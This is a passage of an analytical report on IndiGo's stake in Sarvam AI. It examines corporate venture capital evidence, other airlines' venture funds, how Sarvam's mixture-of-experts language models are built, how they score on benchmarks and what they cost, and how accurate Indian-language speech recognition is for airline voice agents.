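The evidence that corporate investors help start-ups is stronger. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) compared venture-backed American companies that went public between 1980 and 2004. Those with a corporate investor produced about 27% more patents in the three years before their flotation than those with only independent venture investors, and about 45% more in the first four years from the flotation. Because corporate investors might simply have picked more inventive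 companies, the paper also compared similar start-ups before and after they received the investment, and again found an advantage. It attributed this to the parent company's knowledge of the technology and to greater patience with failure.

HCLTech fits that explanation better than IndiGo does, because it employs engineers who build AI systems. IndiGo knows how an airline works, which may help Sarvam make a useful product but probably not a better language model. Patents are also a poor measure of success in AI, because companies publish some advances and keep others secret.

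Corporate venture investments also seem to do better when the two businesses are closely related. *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) examined more than 30,000 venture investments made between 1983 and 1994. About 35% of the companies with corporate backing had gone public, compared with about 31% of those with independent backing, and the rate was higher still when the start-up's business was related to the investor's. Corporate programmes without a clear strategic focus often closed after a few investments. Sarvam is connected to IndiGo as a supplier, but less closely than an aircraft parts maker such as Jeh Aerospace.

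Parent companies seem to gain mainly by learning. *When Do Incumbents Learn from Entrepreneurial Ventures?* (Dushnitsky and Lenox, 2005) found that American public companies that invested more in start-ups later took out more patents. The effect was larger among companies that already had the expertise to use what they learned. *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (Ma, 2020) studied programmes that American public companies started between 1980 and 2006. Companies tended to start them after their own innovation had weakened and close them after about four years, once it had recovered. An airline buys most of its technology and has few patents, so these results are only a loose guide to what IndiGo might learn. The four-year figure is more worrying for Sarvam, because its shareholder may lose interest well before their joint work is finished.

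### Other airlines' venture funds

JetBlue, an American airline, started its venture arm in 2016 and sold it in 2025 to SKY Leasing, an aircraft investment firm. In a deal that closely resembles IndiGo's, the venture arm bought shares in Gladly, which makes customer-service software that JetBlue also used. Two of its more ambitious investments, both in aircraft, failed. Zunum Aero, which was developing a hybrid-electric aeroplane, ran out of money, and Universal Hydrogen closed in 2024.

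JetBlue's fund also backed Joby Aviation, an American developer of electric air taxis, in 2018. Four years later Delta Air Lines, a much larger competitor, invested $60 million in Joby and agreed to invest more if Joby met certain targets. The agreement made their partnership exclusive in the United States and Britain for five years from the start of service. JetBlue's earlier stake did not stop Delta from getting these terms. IndiGo would need a similar clause to keep Sarvam from selling an airline product to Air India.

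United Airlines Ventures, launched in 2021, has often invested in companies from which United also orders products. It invested in Heart Aerospace, a Swedish developer of electric aeroplanes, and United agreed to buy 100 of Heart's 19-seat aircraft if they met its requirements. Heart later abandoned that design for a larger one. In 2023 United started a fund for cleaner aviation fuel with partners including Air Canada, and JetBlue's venture arm later joined. Competing airlines can evidently invest together when they need the same product. Neither United nor JetBlue has published separate returns for its venture arm, so it is hard to tell whether the investments made money.

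Archer Aviation dealt with both United and IndiGo's founding shareholder, InterGlobe Enterprises. In November 2023, InterGlobe and Archer announced a plan to start air taxi services in Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru in 2026, with up to 200 aircraft. In an article reposted by Infinity Compliance, an unnamed person blamed the plan's collapse on Archer, which "couldn't deliver on the timelines they committed to". The article does not include Archer's side.

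United owned shares in Archer and had paid a $10 million deposit on 100 aircraft. The two companies planned to open a route between Manhattan and Newark airport in 2025, but missed that date as well. IndiGo Ventures turned to Archer's Indian competitor, Sarla Aviation, investing at the same valuation the venture firm Accel had accepted a year earlier. Sarvam, unlike Sarla, already has working products, so IndiGo can find out much sooner whether they are good.

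## How Sarvam's language models work and how well they perform

In March 2026, Sarvam released its main language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, as open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters and run and test them on their own computers. The names give the approximate number of parameters in billions. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use free of charge, so IndiGo and Air India could each have used either model without paying Sarvam. Sarvam earns money by running the models for customers, adapting them and connecting them to other software.

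According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the 30B model at first ran Samvaad, the company's voice-agent platform, and the 105B model ran the Indus assistant. Hugging Face's *sarvam-30b* reproduces a description of the 30B model as able to handle multilingual phone calls while using software tools. By November 2026, Sarvam was using a newer version of the 105B model in its voice agents and no longer included the 30B model on its price list, so an airline that signed up now would probably get the larger model.

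### Training

Sarvam trained both models from scratch, whereas it had built its previous model, Sarvam M, on a model from the French company Mistral. It trained the new models in India on computers subsidized by the government's IndiaAI Mission.

In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The company trained Sarvam 30B on 16 trillion tokens and Sarvam 105B on 12 trillion. The text included web pages, computer code, mathematics and specialist material, some of which Sarvam generated artificially. The company devoted a "substantial portion" of the training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. A final phase used longer documents to extend the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, to 128,000 tokens for the larger model and about 65,000 for the smaller.

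Sarvam then trained the models on prompts paired with good answers. It found that most public collections consisted of easy, repetitive prompts, so it wrote harder ones. It also added records of AI agents using tools, and examples of how to respond to dangerous requests, including some specific to India.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. Sarvam scored some attempts automatically, for example by running the code a model had written, and others against a list of criteria. It then compared each score with the average for the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Sarvam therefore used most of its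 computing power on tasks that the model could solve only some of the time.

None of the training Sarvam describes was specific to airlines. IndiGo would have to supply its fares, rules and flight times with each request, or let the model look them up.

### Mixture of experts

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of a model's parameters among many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. The experts learn to divide the work in whatever way helps prediction. This division is often hard to describe and does not correspond to subjects such as Hindi or refunds.

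Sarvam 105B has 32 layers, 31 of which contain experts, according to Nvidia, whose engineers helped to build the models. In each of the 31 layers, a token goes through these steps:

1. The attention mechanism combines information from earlier tokens with the current one, which the model represents as a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network called the router gives each of the layer's 128 experts a score for this token.
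3. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. A ninth, shared expert processes every token, whatever the scores.
4. The layer multiplies the output of each chosen expert by a weight based on its score, adds the results together with the shared expert's output, and passes the total to the next layer.

Suppose a layer had only four experts, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ran the two with the highest scores. Dividing each of those two scores by their sum, 1.5, gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first expert's output were 10 and the second's 5, the combined output would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. (In the real model, each output is a list of 4,096 numbers.) A router can end up choosing the same few experts repeatedly and leaving the others underused, so Sarvam adjusts the scores during training to spread the work.

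Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, the model card for one version of the files, lists 10.3 billion active parameters. ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* reported 9 billion at the launch in February. The higher figure fits the published dimensions well. If each expert consists of three tables of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, as is usual, it has about 25.2 million parameters. The 31 layers contain 3,968 routed experts, which together have about 99.9 billion parameters, nearly the whole model. The nine experts active in each layer account for 7.0 billion of the active parameters, which leaves 3.3 billion for attention and the other parts that every token uses.

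Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Sarvam 105B therefore needs about 21 billion operations per token, about a tenth of the 210 billion needed by a dense model with 105 billion parameters. Sarvam 30B uses an even smaller share of its parameters, with 2.4 billion active out of 32.2 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 30B (High) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

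The computer still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, Sarvam 105B takes up about 210 gigabytes. Sarvam has also published a 65-gigabyte compressed version, which fits on a single Nvidia workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

A busy service also has to read most of the experts from memory at every step. If 32 callers are each waiting for a token and the router picks experts at random, the chance that a given expert is idle is (120/128)³², or about 13%. The chip then reads about 87% of the experts in each layer, although the 32 callers share those reads. The reduction in computation is therefore a poor guide to how much money the service saves.

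### Tokens and Indian languages

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually consists of the most common letter sequences in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens and Hindi words break into many pieces.

The question "When is my flight?" can be translated into Hindi as "मेरी फ्लाइट कब है?" Both versions have four words and 18 characters, counting spaces, vowel signs and the question mark. In the standard computer encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three, so the English question has 18 bytes and the Hindi one 46. A tokenizer with no Devanagari in its vocabulary would split the Hindi question into single bytes, producing 46 tokens. One whose vocabulary included all four Hindi words would produce five tokens, including one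 for the question mark.

Real tokenizers fall between these extremes. Sarvam designed its own for all 22 scheduled languages and their 12 scripts, so it probably needs close to five tokens for such a common sentence, but the company has published only averages per word. By Sarvam's measurements, its tokenizer needs fewer tokens per word than other open-source tokenizers, with the largest gains in languages with little digital text, such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. After building an earlier translation model on Google's Gemma 3, Sarvam still wanted better tokenizer support for some languages, including Santali and Manipuri, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*.

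Providers charge by the token and a model writes one token at a time, so a reply with more tokens costs more and takes longer. A spoken reply of 20 words needs 30 tokens at 1.5 tokens per word and 90 at 4.5. If each token takes 15 milliseconds, the 30-token reply is complete in 0.45 seconds, while the 90-token reply takes 1.35 seconds and costs three times as much. The advantage is smaller for passengers who write Hindi in Latin letters ("Meri flight kab hai?" has only 20 bytes), and it largely disappears for those who use English.

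### Making the models faster

Nvidia and Sarvam tuned the 30B model for voice agents, which have to answer quickly. For 95% of requests, they aimed to deliver the first token within one second and each later token within 15 milliseconds of the one before. Their test requests averaged 3,584 tokens of input and 128 tokens of output. Long inputs and short outputs are realistic for customer-service calls, in which the model processes its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply.

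The engineers began with two of Nvidia's H100 chips and measured how long each operation took. The experts were already efficient. Much of the waste was in the small steps around them, especially the router, which took 560 microseconds per layer. Combining the router's operations into one reduced its time to 134 microseconds. Similar changes elsewhere helped cut the time to process a prompt from 3.4 to about 2.6 milliseconds per layer.

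The engineers next improved scheduling. Reading a prompt mostly requires calculation, while writing a reply mostly requires fetching data from memory, so having a chip do some of each at the same time raised total output by 15%. In a separate setup, they used one H100 only for reading prompts and the other only for writing replies, and each user then received tokens 1.5 times as fast as at the start.

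Nvidia says the changes together doubled output on the H100. A newer Blackwell chip, running a version of the model compressed to about four bits per parameter, doubled it again. The total increase is fourfold at 75 tokens a second per user, a speed slightly above the original target.

The cost per token will have fallen by less than that, because a Blackwell chip is more expensive than an H100. Nvidia sells both chips and became a Sarvam shareholder in August. Its baseline was Sarvam's own model before tuning, so the result does not show that Sarvam's model is cheaper to run than a competitor's. Sarvam compared its 30B model with a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, running both on the H100. Sarvam's model produced three to six times as much text per chip, and up to ten times as much in Indian languages once the tokenizer's savings were included. But Sarvam had rewritten the software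 around its own model, and the same effort on Qwen3 would presumably narrow the gap.

### Sarvam's own test results

When it released the models, Sarvam compared the larger one with three open-weight models of similar size from 2025: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
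|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Math500) | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Following instructions (IF Eval) | 84.8 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| Simulated customer service (Tau2) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |

The Tau2 result is the most relevant to an airline. Sarvam 105B came first on Tau2, and in a second comparison it also scored higher on that test than four larger models, including OpenAI's o4-mini (65.9) and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet (64.0). It came last of those five at repairing software. Sarvam acknowledged that the larger models were from the previous generation.

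The 30B model did much worse at simulated customer service, although Sarvam had chosen it for voice agents. It scored 45.7, the lowest of the five models with a result, while Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash scored 79.5. Sarvam's article gives two scores for the 30B model on one mathematics contest, 80.0 in a table and 88.3 in the text. The second is the 105B model's score, so it is probably a copying mistake.

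Sarvam wrote its own test for Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages, each in both native and Latin script, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons on average and Sarvam 30B won 89%. Using both scripts was a good choice, because many Indians type their own languages in Latin letters. But translated English prompts are not what Indian customers would naturally ask, and the win rates depend on which models Sarvam's were compared with. Only 50 of the 110 original prompts were general conversation, while the rest covered science, mathematics and coding, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model would handle customer service tasks such as explaining a refund in Tamil.

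### Independent results

Outside testing produced less favorable results. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, published in April by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), gave the larger model 18 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, which averages the results of several difficult tests. GLM-4.5-Air scored 23 and gpt-oss-120B scored 33. The 30B model scored 12, against 30 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Sarvam's own table had put the 105B model ahead of GLM-4.5-Air on most tests. Some of the tests Sarvam used, such as Math500, are so easy that they barely distinguish current models, and the index contains harder ones.

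OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best model of early 2026, was far ahead of both. It led the index with 51 points when the firm introduced the fourth version, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The firm probably tested Sarvam on that version. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Sarvam 105B on seven of eight shared tests in LLM Stats' *Kimi K2.5 vs Sarvam-105B Comparison* (2026).

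Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam 105B was relatively strong at working with tools. It scored 25 on the firm's measure of agent performance, compared with 21 for GLM-4.5-Air, which gives some support to Sarvam's result on Tau2. But on a hard test of working in a computer terminal, Sarvam 105B completed only 1.5% of the tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air.

Its most worrying result for use in customer service was a score of −60 on a test of factual knowledge. The test adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives zero when a model declines to answer. A score of −60 means that at most 20% of the answers were right and at least 60% were wrong. Artificial Analysis found that both Sarvam models tended to answer when they should have declined. A passenger who asked about an unusual visa rule might get a made-up answer that sounds confident.

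### The November update

Sarvam released new weights for the larger model on 22 November 2026 as Sarvam-105B-1711. The design is the same, with about 10.3 billion active parameters. On the company's own tests, the average over eight tasks for conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, according to the Taiwanese news report *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). The score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. Although the old model had won 90% of its comparisons in March, it still had a lot of room for improvement.

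*India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) reports a comparison of Sarvam's model with closed models of late 2026. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 on the eight tasks, practically the same as Sarvam's model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 66.3. The figures come from a user's post on X, and the model card describes the results as internal tests, not trials in real call centres. Sarvam places its model in the "Flash-Lite" class of small, cheap models. It did not include the far more capable models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the comparison.

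Independent results for the new weights are scarce. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* lists the 105B model but has no score for it on the current version of the index, which uses different tests. The April result is too old to show how well the new weights perform, and the only figure for the size of the improvement comes from Sarvam.

Airline callers may not get the performance measured in these tests. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, the current guide for software developers, describes a separate conversational version for voice agents. This version has a context window of 32,000 tokens and cannot "reason", or write out intermediate steps before it answers. The restriction makes sense on the telephone, since 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 15 milliseconds each would keep a caller waiting for 15 seconds. Artificial Analysis tested the models with reasoning switched on, and Sarvam apparently did the same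 in March, so IndiGo would need to test the conversational version separately.

### Prices

Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* lists the 105B model at ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. Input that the system has recently processed and stored costs ₹0.25 per million tokens. Faisal's *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (2026) reports a "blended" price of ₹13.75 per million tokens, two-thirds lower than before. This is the average price with three input tokens for every output token: (3 × 10 + 25) / 4 = 13.75.

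Sarvam advertises the model at less than a fifth of the price of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The post that Kanchwala quotes converts ₹25 to $0.15 and compares it with $0.85 for Google's model. But LiteLLM, a software tool for connecting to AI models, uses a rate of ₹94 to the dollar for Sarvam's prices, which would make ₹25 about $0.27. The $0.15 matches the blended price, so the comparison holds only if the Google figure is also blended.

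Sarvam's service, called Token Factory, also offers several other companies' models. The table shows what a call with ten exchanges, each the size of Nvidia's test requests, would cost at those models' list prices. The last column assumes 6.15 million calls a year, one for every twenty IndiGo passengers.

| Model | Input / output, ₹ per million tokens | One call, ₹ | One year, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|---|
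| Sarvam 105B | 10 / 25 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.5 / 45 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35 / 90 | 1.37 | 0.84 |
| GLM-5.3 | 126 / 390 | 5.02 | 3.08 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 200 / 950 | 8.38 | 5.16 |

These amounts leave out speech, which would cost more than the cheapest language models. They also assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, which favours models whose tokenizers are less efficient for Indian languages. Sarvam is only slightly cheaper than GLM-5.3 Flash, and its price is an introductory offer that runs until the end of 2026. The model was free in April, and an undated Sarvam AI price list gives lower prices than the current offer, at ₹4 for input and ₹16 for output.

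### The trillion-parameter plan

At Epoch, a conference it held in Bengaluru on 30 July 2026, Sarvam announced a model that would have more than a trillion parameters, about ten times as many as Sarvam 105B. Sarvam intends to train it from scratch in India and charge a fifth of what global rivals do, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

The promised price is hard to interpret because it depends on which rivals Sarvam has in mind and what they charge when the model appears. A fifth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's current output price would be ₹190 per million tokens, more than seven times Sarvam 105B's. The new model will cost more to run than Sarvam 105B, which needs only one 96-gigabyte card. A trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, so the new model's weights alone would fill more than five of these cards.

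Sarvam expected to finish the large model within six months, according to 金融界's *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (2026), a machine-written Chinese report that is a weak source for the date. That would mean by the end of January 2027. The further releases Kumar promised on 22 November were for vision, speech and small devices. The large model is for coding, cybersecurity and science, so it may matter more to IndiGo's software engineers than to its passengers.

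### Whether a cheaper model is enough

Many of the questions passengers ask an airline are simple. To tell a caller whether a flight is on time, a model has to understand the question, look up the flight and put the answer into a sentence. This does not require advanced mathematics, and Sarvam's poor score for factual knowledge matters less because the facts come from the airline's own systems. If a lookup fails, however, the model's tendency to answer anyway becomes a problem, and IndiGo would need software to stop it from guessing.

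Sarvam sells an even cheaper product for some of this work. Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time* describes Prism, a model built on Sarvam 105B that makes decisions in 44 milliseconds. It produces probabilities instead of text, so it could estimate whether a message is about baggage, a refund or a missed connection and route it accordingly. At ₹4 per million input tokens, sorting a 1,000-token message costs less than half a paisa.

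Changing a booking is harder because the agent has to complete several steps, and an error at any of them can make the whole task fail. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 77% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. A model that is slightly more reliable at each step can therefore greatly reduce the number of passengers who have to call again.

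Using a weak model for such tasks saves little. GLM-5.3 costs ₹4.63 more per call than Sarvam 105B, based on the table's figures. If each call the agent fails to resolve goes to an employee at a cost of ₹50 (an assumption, since IndiGo has not published its costs), GLM-5.3 recovers its extra cost by resolving an extra 9% of calls. If 3,000 of the 3,584 input tokens in each exchange are repeats that can be stored, the difference falls to ₹1.74 and the required improvement to 3.5%. The required improvement would be about 7% if GLM-5.3 needed twice as many tokens for Indian languages. Neither Sarvam nor IndiGo has published a test showing whether a stronger model would resolve that many more calls.

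Price is therefore a weaker reason for IndiGo to choose Sarvam than speed, fluency in Indian languages and the freedom to run the model on IndiGo's own machines. The airline could use Sarvam's model for simple questions and pass refunds and complicated changes to a stronger model or an employee.

The airline would also need more capacity than Sarvam's standard plans provide. At ten exchanges per call, 6.15 million calls a year average about 117 requests a minute, below the 300 that the Growth plan allows for the 105B model. But fog in Delhi could easily triple call volume and push the airline over that limit.

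## Speech recognition and synthetic speech in Indian languages

When a language model answers a passenger on the telephone, other software turns the passenger's speech into text and the model's reply into speech. Transcription mistakes are hard to correct later. If a passenger says "Tuesday" and the transcript has "Thursday", even an excellent language model will look up the wrong flight.

### From question to answer

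Suppose a passenger phones IndiGo and asks, "Meri kal ki flight kab hai?" ("When is my flight tomorrow?"). A voice agent built from Sarvam's models would handle the question in five steps:

1. The telephone network delivers the passenger's voice as a stream of short pieces of audio.
2. A voice activity detector sorts the pieces into speech and silence. Once the silence has lasted long enough, the agent treats the question as complete.
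3. Saaras, the speech-recognition model, turns the audio into text. In streaming mode it begins while the passenger is still talking.
4. The language model reads the text and writes a reply.
5. Bulbul, the text-to-speech model, turns the reply into audio. It can start on the first few words while the language model writes the rest.

The table covers the time from the passenger's last word to the first sound of the reply. Sarvam has published few delay figures for the separate stages, so the table combines those figures with assumptions.

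| Stage | Delay, milliseconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone network, both directions | 150 | Assumption |
| Waiting to see if the passenger has finished | 500 | Assumption |
| Completing the transcript | 150 | Sarvam's limit for the first text in its fastest mode |
| First token of the reply | 300 | Assumption |
| Next 12 tokens | 180 | Nvidia and Sarvam's target of 15 ms each |
| Starting the synthetic voice | 200 | Assumption |
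| Total | 1,480 | |

The 150-millisecond limit comes from Sarvam's *Introducing Saaras V3*, but finishing a transcript may take longer than starting one. People in conversation leave about 0.2 seconds between turns, so a passenger would notice a pause of 1.5 seconds. A lookup makes the pause longer because the language model has to run twice, first to write the request to the airline's system and then to put the result into words. If the request takes 20 tokens and the airline's system takes 400 milliseconds to respond, the lookup adds one second.

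The longest delay in the table is the wait for silence. Cutting it to 200 milliseconds would make the agent feel much quicker, but the agent would interrupt people who pause halfway through a booking reference to check the next letter.

The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), citing Sarvam's website, gives a much lower figure of under 500 milliseconds for Sarvam's conversational platform. Half a second of silence would use up all of that time, so the figure is probably measured from the moment the agent treats the caller as finished, or covers only some of the stages.

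Some newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT Realtime, replace the whole chain, taking in speech and producing speech directly. This saves the time spent passing text between models and preserves information that a transcript loses, such as whether the caller sounds angry or unsure.

The chain is easier for an airline to control. Software can compare a booking reference in the transcript with the database, and it can block a bad reply before the synthetic voice reads it out. A direct model can also supply a transcript, but if a separate model writes it, the transcript may differ from what the main model responded to. Sarvam Audio, another of the company's models, is between the two designs because it feeds speech into a language model but produces text.

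### Word error rate

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. A tester compares the system's transcript with one that people have checked, and counts the words the system replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a passenger says the ten-word sentence "Please move my Delhi flight from Monday to Tuesday morning," and the system transcribes it as "Please move Delhi flight from Monday to Thursday morning yes." The transcript has one deletion ("my"), one substitution ("Thursday") and one insertion ("yes"), so the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. Only the substitution matters to the passenger. A transcript with that mistake alone would have an error rate of only 10% but would still give the wrong day.

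The rate can exceed 100%, because a system can add more words than the speaker said. The standard formula can also count correct words as errors. Sarvam's *Evaluating Indian Language ASR* (ASR is automatic speech recognition) gives the example of a five-word Hindi sentence meaning "He went to the doctor". If the checked transcript has "doctor" in Latin letters and the system writes it in Devanagari, the formula gives an error rate of 20%, even though the system got every word right.

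One remedy is to list every acceptable spelling of each word and count a match with any of them as correct. Sarvam also recommends scoring separately whether a transcript keeps the meaning and whether it gets names, dates and numbers right. In its banking example, one wrong digit in an account number leaves the caller's intention clear but causes the transfer to fail.

### Why Indian telephone calls are difficult

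A traditional telephone line samples the voice 8,000 times a second, which captures frequencies only up to 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" is above that limit, so people spelling a name over the phone say "S for sugar". Street noise and a weak mobile signal obscure more of the speech.

Callers also switch languages, sometimes within a single number. In an example from Sarvam's *Saaras*, a guide for software developers, a speaker reads out a phone number as "nau aath chaar zero nau paanch zero", with Hindi words for nine, eight, four and five and the English word for zero. The Saaras model can write this as digits or word for word. It can also detect the caller's language, but closely related languages are easy to confuse. Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core*, which describes a competing model, reports that the model labels Bhojpuri, Maithili and Urdu as Hindi too often.

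The best measurements of these difficulties are in *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and the digital platform Josh Talks, collected 536 hours of unscripted conversation from 36,691 people in 15 languages. They tested 14 speech-recognition systems on the recordings, counting alternative spellings as correct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 13.4% on the clearest quarter of the recordings and 23.4% on the poorest quarter. Amazon's system made errors in 10.5% of words in clips longer than five seconds and 18.7% in clips shorter than two seconds. Many of the answers passengers give an airline, such as "Patna", "two bags" or "no", last less than two seconds.

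Error rates also varied widely depending on where speakers lived. The average across four systems ranged from about 4% in Nainital district, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in one part of Kerala. For Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, more than a thousand kilometres from home, rates were 55% to 65%. Airlines carry many people who have moved across the country for work, so IndiGo could expect more such callers than a local business would.

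Names are another weakness. The latest version of Saaras lets a customer supply up to 50 key terms for the model to favour, too few for the names of IndiGo's 142 destinations. If the agent recognized the caller's phone number, it could instead load that passenger's name, cities and booking reference.

### Booking references

A speech recognition system can have a low average error rate and still often get important details wrong. Suppose it gets each character of a six-character booking reference right 97% of the time, and that errors are independent. It would then get all six right 0.97⁶, or about 83%, of the time, so about one reference in six would contain a mistake. If one IndiGo passenger in twenty phoned and gave a reference, there would be 17,000 calls a day and about 2,800 wrong references. Getting 99% of references right would require 99.83% accuracy per character.

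The agent can catch most of these mistakes by checking the reference against the airline's bookings and asking the passenger to repeat it if none matches. Six characters, each a letter or a digit, allow 36⁶ combinations, or about 2.2 billion. If IndiGo had 10 million current bookings, spread evenly over those combinations, a misheard reference would match another passenger's booking about once in 218 times. Fewer than one call in a thousand would then end up with the wrong booking, and asking for the surname would catch most of those errors.

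A database check does not catch a day misheard as "Thursday", because IndiGo also has flights on Thursday. The agent has to read dates and destinations back and ask the passenger to confirm them. If passengers notice nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 10% falls to 1%.

A voice agent that asks for confirmation has to recognize the word "no", and even good systems sometimes miss it. Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026) compares seven systems on eight languages of the *Voice of India* test. Sarvam Audio had the best result on negations, but it still left out 1.0% of about 45,000 and replaced another 3.9% with a different word. An agent should therefore wait for a clear "yes" before it acts.

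Microsoft's system wrote a clock time in more than 3,200 of about 155,000 clips in which no speaker mentioned a time. For example, it turned the Bengali for "two calls" into "2:00". None of the other six systems, including Sarvam's, did this. An airline agent that received this "2:00" might search for an afternoon flight the passenger never asked for.

### How accurate Sarvam's speech recognition is

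Sarvam's own published results are worse than the independent ones. Saaras v2.5, released in June 2025, had a word error rate of about 22% on *IndicVoices*, a public collection of Indian speech. Sarvam reported 19.31% for Saaras v3 on the collection's ten most popular languages. Published results for *IndicVoices* normally use the standard formula, which counts valid alternative spellings as errors. Such spellings probably account for much of the 19%.

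In April 2026, Bhogale and colleagues reported that Sarvam Audio had the lowest error rate in 13 of the 15 languages they tested. Their table shows it with the lowest rate in 12, because IndicConformer, a free model, had a rate 0.1 percentage points lower in Maithili. Sarvam Audio's rate was 5.0% in Hindi but above 20% in Bhojpuri and Maithili.

In August, Josh Talks published newer results from the same test. The table gives error rates, in per cent, for some of the systems and languages.

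| System | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Malayalam | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic-Transcribe-core | 3.5 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Saaras v3 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 4.8 | 6.5 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 20.6 | 27.5 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 19.6 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
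| OpenAI GPT Realtime | 10.3 | 15.8 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 37.6 | 31.2 |

These rates are not comparable with the April ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate in Hindi, for instance, fell from 6.0% to 4.7% between the two reports, probably because the scoring changed.

The OpenAI figures probably describe a transcription model, since Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) has almost identical numbers under the name "OpenAI Realtime Whisper". If so, they are weak evidence that direct speech models understand callers poorly.

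In the same report, Saaras v3 was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than ElevenLabs' system on clips of 14 to 16 seconds and 9.8 points more accurate on clips under two seconds, which would include airline callers' short answers. Of the wrong words Saaras substituted for spoken ones, 6.3% had no support in the audio, compared with 9.9% for ElevenLabs. A language model is more likely to correct a mistake that resembles what the caller said.

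Saaras v3 had a higher error rate than Indic-Transcribe-core in all 15 languages. Bodhan AI developed Indic-Transcribe-core with AI4Bharat, a research group linked to IIT Madras, and lets companies run it themselves free of charge. Bodhan AI gives average error rates of 8.7% for its own model and 10.7% for Saaras v3, but the 15 figures it lists for Saaras v3 average 10.1%, so the gap is 1.4 points rather than 2. IndiGo could not simply replace Saaras v3 with Indic-Transcribe-core, because the latter writes numbers as words. The airline would need more software to extract a booking reference. The model's licence also forbids robocalls, which might rule out automated calls about delays.

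AI4Bharat has connections to both leading models. It helped build *Voice of India*, according to Josh Talks (2026), and worked with Sarvam on another test, described in Sarvam's *Indic DiarBench*. *IndicVoices* (2024) cites an earlier paper on testing Indian speech recognition that Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, wrote with three of the *Voice of India* researchers. Most of the test recordings are private, which makes it harder for any developer to train a model on them.

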